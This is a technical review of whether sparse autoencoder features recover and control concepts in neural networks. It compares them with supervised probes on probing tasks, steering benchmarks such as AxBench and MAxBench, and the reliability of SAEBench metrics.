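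weight of feature i = fᵢdᵢ·(â − c) / ‖â − c‖²

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder column and c is the decoder's offset. The weights of all features add up to 1.

Exchanging a single feature of the supervised dictionary for another led the network to make the same prediction as the real substitution more than 80% of the time. The subject is a weak test, because even an unedited network usually made the same prediction. With SAEs trained on activations from the task, exchanging two to six features could change the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object. With SAEs trained on general web text, edits often required exchanging 32 or more features and sometimes removed almost the entire reconstruction. The web-text SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder columns were frozen at their random initial values, even though many of the web-text SAEs' features had a high F1 for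 names or positions.

The experiments also revealed a failure that Makelov and colleagues call occlusion. In one attention head, the object and the subject affect the output about equally, but the vectors for objects are slightly longer. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs found features for many objects but few subjects. When the researchers shrank the object vectors inside the activations, the SAEs found more subjects. The reconstruction loss depends on the size of a concept's vector, whether or not the concept matters for the output.

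The SAEs in these tests were not well tuned, and better ones changed the result. In a follow-up, Makelov trained SAEs on the task with four sparsity penalties, saved each at 14 points during training, and kept the ones whose edits came closest to the target activations. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, came close to the supervised dictionary when their edits exchanged the same number of features, although they removed more of the activation. TopK SAEs with three active features, one for each attribute, did better than Gated SAEs in most cases. In the 2025 version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues describe both types as competitive with supervised features.

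This is the best result for SAEs in any comparison with supervised features on a language model, but the conditions favoured them. The SAEs were trained only on prompts from one task, and the search selected them using the same kind of edit later used to evaluate them. The result doesn't show whether an SAE trained on general text would do as well after similar tuning.

### Probing on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features with supervised baselines on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The input for each text is Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token. The baselines are logistic regression and four other classifiers, all trained directly on these activations. The SAE method selects the 16 or 128 features whose average values differ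 most between positive and negative training examples, then trains a logistic regression on them. The metric is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

With so many tasks and settings, some SAE will outperform the other methods on some task by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked what a researcher would gain from having SAEs available. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation AUC and measured its test AUC, once with SAEs among the options and once without. An SAE had the best validation AUC on 14 tasks, but including SAEs slightly lowered the average test AUC.

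That is unsurprising with plenty of balanced data, because a probe can find the right direction by itself. SAEs should help most when labels are scarce. Suppose one of 16,384 features matches a concept exactly, and we have 24 examples, half of them positive. An unrelated feature has at most a 1 in 17 million chance of firing on exactly the right 12, so these labels are almost certainly enough to identify the right feature. A probe, by contrast, has to fit several thousand weights with the same 24 labels.

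Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and also tried unbalanced classes and wrong labels. On average, SAEs didn't meaningfully improve results in any of these settings. This suggests that few of the 113 concepts have an exactly matching feature. The evidence isn't conclusive, because using at least 16 features gives up some of the advantage of an exact match, and Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even the true features might help only mildly.

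A feature can match a concept less closely than its label suggests. In one of their examples, a feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. After translation into French, its AUC was 0.64 and it did not fire on the French phrase, so it tracks an English expression rather than the room. On eight tasks with test data altered in this way, SAE classifiers often generalized worse than logistic regression.

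Weak baselines can also make SAEs look better than they are. When both methods used the last token, SAE classifiers beat the baselines on only 2.2% of data sets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use each feature's maximum over the whole text but the baselines still used only one token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

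*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts taken from automatically written descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote texts that contain each concept. The test data also included difficult negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense. Each supervised method had 144 training examples per concept.

The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection score is AUC. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings.

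| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two SAE rows use the same SAEs. Choosing the feature with the training labels, rather than by its description, closes about 90% of the gap to the best method in detection, so most of the SAE's apparent failure comes from inaccurate descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend towards single words and miss more abstract concepts.

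However, a score of 0.917 is less impressive than it looks, because counting words gives 0.914 without using the network. A feature for one typical word could do well on this test, much like the "living room" feature.

The steering scores are a reason not to treat the probe as ground truth. It is nearly the best detector but steers worse than the SAE. To see how this can happen, suppose a concept has the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated disturbance has the direction (1, 1). The best detector is (1, −1), because its inner product with the disturbance is 0 and with the concept is 1. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept. A probe's direction can therefore detect a concept well without matching the direction the network uses to represent it.

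### Attempts to narrow the gap

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features on Gemma-2-9B with user-assigned tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They measured matches with a version of F1 corrected for how common a tag is, discarded features with little apparent effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. When they tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, the SAEs came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights, but still fell short of prompting.

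This confirms that poor descriptions had held SAEs back, but it doesn't show that SAEs match or outperform LoRA, because the two were tested on different concepts. Keeping the 50 best pairs restricts the SAE test to concepts for which the SAE evidently has a feature, while the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on randomly selected AxBench-style ones, which suggests the new ones were easier.

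*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activity fits a concept are often ineffective for steering, and that choosing features by their effect on the output works much better. If so, input labels are the wrong criterion for choosing steering features, whichever extractor scores better on them.

Newer extractors have made little difference to detection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE from *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), and found a slight upward trend over time that was not statistically significant. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the SAE with a form of sparse coding designed to give the same features on every run. On the same 113 tasks, with one or five features per concept, this method came close to the strongest SAEs, so more consistent features did not clearly improve detection.

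Giving the SAE labels during training is another way to narrow the gap. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves one feature for each labelled concept and leaves 10,000 or more others to reconstruct the rest. The design may be practical, but a good score on the reserved features doesn't show what an SAE can find without labels.

### Concept bottleneck models as a partial reference

Labels show when a concept is present, but they don't give its direction. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) get directions for vision networks from concept bottleneck models, where they take the weight vector that predicts each labelled concept as that concept's direction. They call these directions a partial reference. A good SAE should contain the labelled concepts, and may contain many others.

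The cone in the title is the set of all non-negative combinations of some directions. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is the upper right quarter of the plane, which contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−1, 0). For each concept direction v, Rocchi and colleagues look for a sparse non-negative combination v̂ of SAE columns that comes close to it. Coverage is the total squared length of the approximations divided by that of the originals:

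coverage = Σ‖v̂‖² / Σ‖v‖²

They also measure how well all SAE features together predict the bottleneck model's concept values (R²), whether the most active features and concepts on an image correspond (F1), and how strongly individual features correlate with concepts in direction and value (alignment). As a check, they compare trained TopK SAEs with untrained ones. Here are two of their six comparisons.

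| Network and images | SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Untrained | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50, birds | Untrained | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The untrained SAE scores higher on coverage in all six. Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of structure in random directions, and a geometric argument supports their explanation. Their SAEs have twice as many features as the network has dimensions. By a classical theorem, that many random directions have an even chance of forming a cone that fills the entire space, so only the sparsity requirement keeps coverage below 1.

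They prefer ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs partly because these have a coverage of about 0.73 on birds with ResNet-50, compared with 0.25 for TopK. But an untrained SAE gets 0.65, which weakens that conclusion. ReLU and JumpReLU also have a higher R² than TopK, but the difference is small (0.98 compared with 0.96).

The alignment score also conflicts with treating the labelled concepts as a partial reference. It is computed by matching each SAE feature to its closest labelled concept and averaging over the features, so an SAE that matched every labelled concept perfectly but also found thousands of unlabelled ones would get a low score. Averaging over the labelled concepts instead would avoid this. The decline in alignment that Rocchi and colleagues observed in larger SAEs may therefore partly reflect features for concepts that nobody had labelled.

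### What follows when a probe wins

A probe is trained on labels for a chosen concept, while an SAE is trained without labels for the concepts an evaluator will later test. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) therefore treats the two methods as answers to different questions. Its probe predicted errors in estimating a neutrino's direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for the same property.

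Such a result shows that the information is present and linearly readable. The SAE may still have captured the concept but spread it over several features, as happened with many of the chess properties.

The labels may also be wrong. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks uses CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of these labels. Judged against the votes, an SAE feature for ungrammatical text was about as accurate as logistic regression overall. It was considerably more accurate on the sentences with disputed labels, so it must have been less accurate on the rest. Scoring it against the original labels would count its correct answers on the disputed sentences as errors. If the labels are poor, a supervised extractor can score higher than an SAE by reproducing their errors.

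The lack of labels only partly explains why SAEs do worse, though. Kantamneni and colleagues gave both methods the same labels, and SAEs still brought no benefit. Probes also did much better than standard SAEs on synthetic activations, where the labels are perfect. And an SAE that needs 128 features to match a probe has preserved the information about the concept without isolating it.

### Known and unknown concepts

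Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Detection and steering start with a concept that someone has already specified, and many good methods exist for that. A classifier on SAE features also has at most as much information as one on the original activations, because reconstruction can't add any. In their view, SAEs are most useful for producing a manageable list of candidate concepts when nobody knows what to look for. "Unknown" here means that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question, even if the concept is familiar.

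Their main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, prompting or the embeddings alone, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, a language model's feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line of a couplet, which ended in that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed it.

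A feature's imperfections matter less when researchers use it to generate hypotheses. If a feature for "surprise" misses half of all surprising headlines, it is a poor detector, but it may still suggest a hypothesis about surprise. Researchers can then label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

This is a good argument for using SAEs, but it also means that successful discovery is weak evidence of recovery. The "surprise" feature would count as a success even with a recall of 0.5. Peng, Movva and colleagues concede that the distinction between known and unknown concepts may not fully explain the results, since some studies report that SAEs do well on known concepts.

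An evaluation could test discovery and recovery together by withholding the concepts from the people who run the extractor:

1. The evaluator labels a set of texts for, say, 100 concepts, confirms with probes that the activations contain them, and keeps the list secret.
2. The other team trains an extractor on separate, unlabelled text. It submits a fixed number of features, each with a description and a threshold for firing.
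3. The evaluator matches descriptions to the secret concepts without looking at how the features behave, and then computes each matched feature's F1 on the labelled texts.

A feature passes only if its description names the concept and its activity tracks the concept's presence. Recovery is measured as the share of the 100 concepts that have a passing feature. A low share is ambiguous because the extractor may have found real concepts that are not on the list. To check submitted features that match nothing on the list, the evaluator could label new texts using each feature's description and test whether the feature's activity matches those labels.

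The test also needs a baseline. A language model could read a sample of the texts and propose concepts without access to activations, and researchers could then train a probe for each one. If this method finds as many of the 100 concepts as the SAE does, the SAE has no advantage in discovery. AxBench is unsuitable for this comparison because its concepts came from the SAEs' own feature descriptions. Steerling-8B's library of built-in concepts would be a better source.

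### Conditions for a like-for-like comparison

For known concepts, a fair comparison between an SAE and a supervised extractor has to meet four conditions.

Both methods should use activations from the same network, layer and token positions. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of SAE classifiers that use the whole text with baselines that use only the last token shows how much this matters. AxBench has a smaller mismatch because it applies SAEs trained on the base Gemma-2-2B model to the instruction-tuned version.

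The sparse autoencoder's features should be selected with the same labels that the supervised extractor uses. Otherwise the score partly measures the quality of the feature descriptions, as with the scores of 0.695 and 0.917 in AxBench. For steering, the strength should also be tuned equally for both methods, on the same concepts.

A probe reduces the whole activation to one number, so the strictest comparison allows the SAE one feature per concept. If the SAE may use 16 features, a classifier trained on the 16 best neurons or principal components is a useful control. The number of features to choose from also matters, because among tens of thousands, some will fit a concept by chance. For this reason, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random components remained competitive in probing with a few selected features. An untrained SAE of the same width should therefore go through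 the same selection.

Researchers should choose the SAE, the features and the thresholds before looking at the held-out test set. At least some of the test data should break the usual correlations, for instance through translation, because a random split of English sentences would not have exposed the "living room" feature.

Comparing two SAEs also requires matching their sparsity and reconstruction error. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes an unusually careful comparison between a new SAE and a standard one. Their reconstruction errors differ by 0.3%, and the 113 tasks are grouped into 60 families so that similar tasks don't count as independent evidence. In this comparison, the new SAE showed no advantage with one, two or five features per concept.

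## Whether a matched feature controls its concept

A feature can match a concept's labels even if the network never uses the concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on the sentence vectors still distinguished past from present with about 80% accuracy, much the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Most of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors started from random values instead, accuracy in one type of network fell from 82% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

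*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the network does its main task. Activation patching instead inserts activations from a different input. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, removal tests whether the network needs the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Steering a feature is closer to patching. It also differs from the method behind TAPAScore, which edits the input image and observes the features.

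### A grammar with four labelled concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested matching and steering on the same features. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, so each sentence has exact labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The researchers could set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain anywhere from 0 to 1 in the training data by oversampling positive sentences about science. In the test sentences, the concepts varied independently.

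They compared probes with several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. One kind, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), encodes the difference between the activations of two sentences. Probes had by far the highest MCC until the training correlation reached about 0.9. SSAEs and TopK SAEs did best among the methods without labels, and public SAEs trained on general text did about as well. The ranking was similar when they correlated the past tense with the passive voice instead, except that the public SAEs were much better at finding the past tense.

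The DCI-ES scores indicated that most features served one concept but each concept involved several features. To count the features per concept, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of them. For most types of SAE, performance levelled off at about ten features. For ReLU SAEs, it was still rising at 50, but these SAEs were hardly sparse, with about half of their features active on a typical input, so this result provides little evidence about the SAEs that researchers normally use.

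Based on these results, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature would not affect other concepts. If steering failed, they expected this to be because one feature out of ten was too weak to change its own concept.

### Steering one feature and measuring the rest

The steering experiment had four steps.

1. For each concept value, such as "past", select the feature that correlates with it most.
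2. Encode a sentence's activations and set the selected feature to five times its maximum on the training data.
3. Decode the features and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct in the original activation.
4. Run the rest of the network and use probes at the last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of all 11 concept values.

Step 3 prevents reconstruction errors from affecting the result. With a linear decoder, the whole edit amounts to adding a multiple of one decoder column:

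ã = a + (5m − fᵢ)dᵢ

Here a is the original activation, fᵢ is the feature's original value, m is its maximum and dᵢ is its column. Matching features to labels tests the encoder, which computes fᵢ, while steering tests the column dᵢ. An SAE can get the encoder right and the column wrong, as Chanin's improved SAEs did on synthetic data. Steering with a column that contains parts of other concepts would also change those concepts.

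Mueller and colleagues summarize the effects with two scores. *Selectivity* measures whether a feature affects only its own concept. It is the size of the feature's effect on its own concept value divided by the total size of its effects on values of other concepts. *Independence* measures whether a concept responds only to its own feature. It is the same effect divided by the total effect that the features for other concepts have on this concept value. Both scores leave out other values of the same concept, because making "past" more likely necessarily makes "present" less likely.

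Suppose that steering three features changes the log-odds as follows.

| Steered feature | Past | Science | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Science | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The feature for "past" has a selectivity of 4/(3 + 1) = 1, because it changes the other two values by as much in total as it changes its own. The independence of "past" is 4/(0.5 + 0.5) = 4, because the other features hardly change its value.

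The published results give the mean over all concept values, with the highest single score in parentheses. The correlation is between science and positive sentiment in the training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia-70M, independence | Pythia-70M, selectivity | Gemma-2-2B, independence | Gemma-2-2B, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
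| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering made the target concept more likely, but it also changed many others. All the mean scores are below 1, so a typical feature's side effects add up to more than its intended effect.

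The scores would be higher if they used the average side effect instead of the sum. There are eight values of other concepts on average, so a feature that changed all of them as much as its own would have a selectivity of about 0.13. A selectivity of 0.84 means that the average side effect is roughly 15% of the intended effect, and 0.25 means about half. Adding more concepts to the test would lower the scores even if each side effect stayed the same size.

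TopK SAEs were more selective than SSAEs in all four comparisons, although SSAEs matched the concepts at least as well. A higher correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective. For TopK SAEs, it lowered selectivity on Pythia and raised it on Gemma.

### Why additive effects can still spill over

The side effects may occur because features interfere with each other inside the network. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. They call the features *disjoint* if the combined effect matches the sum. In the example above, if "past" and "science" are disjoint, steering them together should change the log-odds of "past" by 4.5, of "science" by 6 and of "positive" by 2.

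The observed effects matched the sums almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every type of SAE. But this does not make the features selective. In the example, both features make positive sentiment more likely, and the two side effects add up. Disjointness means that steering one feature does not alter the effect of another, but each feature can still affect several concepts on its own.

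The high R² for SSAEs may not be evidence about the network. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the last layer, where the probes also measure the effects. If no further computation follows an edit, a linear probe's response to adding two vectors together must equal the sum of its responses to adding each one. The SSAE scores in the table then measure only how well the SAE's columns align with the probes' weights.

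The other SAEs were applied to the middle layer, where the same problem is milder. A transformer adds the output of each layer to a running total, so a vector added in the middle is still part of the activation at the end. The probe can respond to that vector even if the layers in between don't use it.

### How far the result depends on the measurement

A probe at the last layer is therefore an imperfect substitute for the model's output. Mueller and colleagues also give a few examples of generated text. When they steered a science feature in Gemma, the prompt "Once upon a time," produced a story about a girl with congenital heart disease. The examples show that steering can affect the output, but there are too few to establish how selective it is.

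The strength of the edit is also a concern, because five times a feature's maximum is far outside its normal range and the probes were trained only on ordinary activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. These are harmless if they differ from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore, but they can also trigger parts of the network that normal inputs never activate, and the output may then look right for the wrong reason.

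Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could notice when an intervention succeeds through a hidden pathway. They gave four language models hidden pathways that were inactive on every normal test prompt, and switched the pathways off to find which interventions depended on them. Measuring how far an activation was from its natural neighbours did not identify those interventions. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful interventions.

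In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neuron activations outside their normal range. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can miss unnatural combinations of activations that are each within their normal range. In one restricted setting on Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30%.

The additivity result also suggests that edit strength is not the main cause of the side effects. Additivity held at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, as expected if effects grow roughly in proportion to the edit. If so, weakening an edit would shrink the intended effect and the side effects together, and selectivity would stay about the same. Reporting selectivity at several strengths would test this directly.

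Much gentler edits also have measurable side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added single decoder columns without amplifying them, for 300 features in each of four models, and counted how many features in a later layer changed, relative to the size of the effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor of a feature's side effects was how crowded its column was by other columns. Features that a predictor selected in advance had fewer side effects on new texts in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, but the benefit was weaker or uncertain in the other two models.

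Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that testing only four concepts limits how far we can generalize. All four are categories, and the sentences are much less varied than ordinary text. The lack of a supervised extractor in the table is a more serious gap. If steering with difference-in-means vectors had similar side effects in the same experiment, the SAEs would not be the cause.

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) includes such comparisons and evaluates generated text instead of probe outputs. It uses six concepts with many possible values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. For each method, it draws random points from the method's representation of a concept, moves the model's activations towards them and has a language model judge the resulting text. A good representation of animals should produce text about animals, and about many different ones. The overall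 score, which goes up to 2, also covers fluency and following instructions.

On Gemma-3-1B, groups of SAE features scored 0.99, while a method based on differences between the average activations for individual animals, countries and so on scored 1.59. Most of this gap may come from where the methods center their points rather than from the directions they use. The better method draws points around the concept's average activation, while the SAE method draws them around zero. Even random points around the concept's average scored 1.39 on this model, though this baseline did much worse on the other three models. The benchmark also checks only whether the target concept appears, so a feature for animals that also turned every sentence into the past tense would not get a lower score.

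### Features that detect and features that drive output

Mueller and colleagues steered the feature that best detected each concept, which may have been the wrong choice. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish features that detect a pattern in the input from features that drive the output. They multiply a feature's decoder column by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens the feature promotes most directly, then compute two scores.

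- The *input score* is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that are also on this list.
- The *output score* measures how much more likely a token on the list becomes when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost 0, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produces a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

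Among 6,800 features from two Gemma models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of the last third of layers. A feature can have an input score of 0 and still detect something. For example, a late feature might fire on "her" when "hair" is likely to come next, but the score would not count this because "her" is not on the list.

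Arad and colleagues report that choosing features by output score improves steering on AxBench two- to threefold over the published SAE scores. In their own runs, removing features with an output score below 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another, so the filter accounts for less than a doubling. Filtering also removes the discarded features' concepts from the evaluation, while competing methods are still scored on all concepts.

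Rankings by other criteria are unreliable too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that replacing half of the top-ranked features with randomly chosen ones ranked slightly lower sometimes improved steering.

Mueller and colleagues checked whether their choice of features explained the side effects. They computed how sensitive the last-layer probe was to each feature, multiplied this by the feature's activity, and steered the feature with the highest average product. This had much larger effects on the target concept, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. The effects of steering two features were still additive.

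Poor selection is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the check scores features only by the size of their effect on the target and ignores their effects on anything else. A better test would choose the most selective feature on one set of sentences and measure its selectivity on another. If that feature also had large side effects, any other single feature in the SAE would be unlikely to do better.

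### What interventions add to matching

Adding interventions to the definition of alignment rules out some false matches. Ravichander and colleagues' tense probes would pass a test based on labels, but removing tense from the activations should not affect a network whose task does not depend on tense. Steering can also show that a feature's column mixes concepts, which a score based only on when the feature fires would not detect.

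A failure to steer is harder to interpret. The feature for "primary" did not make the model write "primary", but "school" is a sensible continuation if the previous word was "primary". The network apparently used the feature correctly, as information about the previous word. The steering test failed because it checked only whether the concept itself appeared in the output.

A network may also represent a concept without acting on it in the way researchers expect. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma-2-2B about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One SAE feature fired on 88% of the invented names and on none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not make the model decline to answer more often. A different direction, based on words that typically begin cautious answers, reduced made-up answers from about 70%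 to 40%. The SAE feature may still represent unfamiliar names correctly, since recognizing an unfamiliar name and declining to answer are different concepts.

Even a feature that the network needs may have no fixed effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues removed nine TopK features together in a task where the prompt assigns labels to certain trigger words. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18%, whereas removing random features with similar activity left it at 94%. When they removed features one at a time, only 3 of the 239 features selected for this and similar tasks changed the output in a consistent direction. This makes sense for a feature that helps to copy a word from the prompt, because its effect has to depend on which word the model is copying, so adding the same vector every time cannot reproduce it.

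A feature can have side effects without being wrong. If a network has learned that one concept makes another more likely, changing the first should affect the second. In *Stories in Space* (2026), relations between concepts predicted the side effects of steering for emotions and for story genres, but not for an arbitrary collection of concepts. Selectivity counts all such effects as errors. To tell these learned effects from errors in the feature, researchers could change the same concept in the text and see which other concepts the network then assigns a higher probability.

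## Whether benchmark scores track recovery of concepts

Researchers can rarely measure recovery directly for SAEs on language models, so they rank SAEs by proxy metrics, which they expect to rise with recovery. New types of SAE are often only slightly better than old ones on these metrics, and later work builds on whichever type scored best. If a metric doesn't track recovery, selecting SAEs by it can favour changes that don't improve recovery.

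SAEBench is the most widely used collection of proxies. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues wrote when they announced it that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". They therefore included eight metrics and chose not to combine them into one score.

### What the proxies compute

One SAEBench metric measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. Another tests for absorption, and a third tests whether the SAE can be used to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The other five come closer to testing whether features match concepts.

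*Sparse probing* uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a profession from a biography. For each task, it selects the k features whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a logistic regression on them and reports the regression's accuracy on new texts. A later variant, sae-probes, uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues.

In *automated interpretation*, a language model reads texts on which a feature fires and describes the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts the feature fires on. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Ten of the 14 texts are random, and most features don't fire on a random text, so answering "no" every time would score about 0.71.

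*RAVEL* tests whether features can change one fact without changing others. It learns which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model's outputs place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures the intended change, the isolation score measures whether other facts stay the same, and the final score is their average. An edit that did nothing would have a cause score of 0 and an isolation score near 1, so its final score would be about 0.5.

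*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. Suppose we train a classifier for professions using only male professors and female nurses, so that it can rely on gender. We then remove the N features most associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

The unbiased accuracy comes from a classifier trained on balanced data. If the biased accuracy is 0.65, the accuracy after removal is 0.79 and the unbiased accuracy is 0.95, SCR is (0.79 − 0.65)/(0.95 − 0.65) = 0.14/0.30, or about 0.47.

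*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains one probe for each of several related concepts, such as four professions. It removes the N features that matter most to one probe and compares how much accuracy each probe loses. If the probe for nurses loses 0.20 in accuracy and the other three lose an average of 0.02, the TPP score is 0.18.

Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretation for all SAE types, but made SCR worse for most types other than Matryoshka.

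### Repeated runs on one SAE

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin first ran each metric five times on the same SAE, a public one with 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation s of the five scores determines how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2·s. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the 95% threshold is 2.78 times √2·s, or about 3.93s.

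| Metric | Mean score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. Chanin treats N = 10 as the standard setting, while Karvonen and colleagues mainly report N = 20, where the same problem occurs. RAVEL looks very stable partly because its two components vary in opposite directions. Their standard deviations are 0.019 and 0.018, about 20 times the standard deviation of their average.

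### Scores over training

Chanin then trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Most metrics improved, but SCR and TPP declined for all four SAEs when N was 50 or more. At N = 10, SCR still declined for both BatchTopK SAEs.

Chanin concludes that these metrics are wrong because they would favour a less trained SAE. This assumes that training improves the features, but in *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with too low an L0 moved away from the correct directions as it trained. The four SAEs here have an L0 of 50 or 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of mixing below about 200 on the same language model. The decline in scores is suspicious, but it could in principle reflect features that got worse.

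A harder test used four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one training setting, with three training runs each. This is closer to the comparisons researchers make when tuning an SAE. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the four settings despite the variation between runs and checkpoints. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or similar basic properties, and the others were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes. The metrics' rankings broadly agreed when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was 0.08 for the four similar SAEs.

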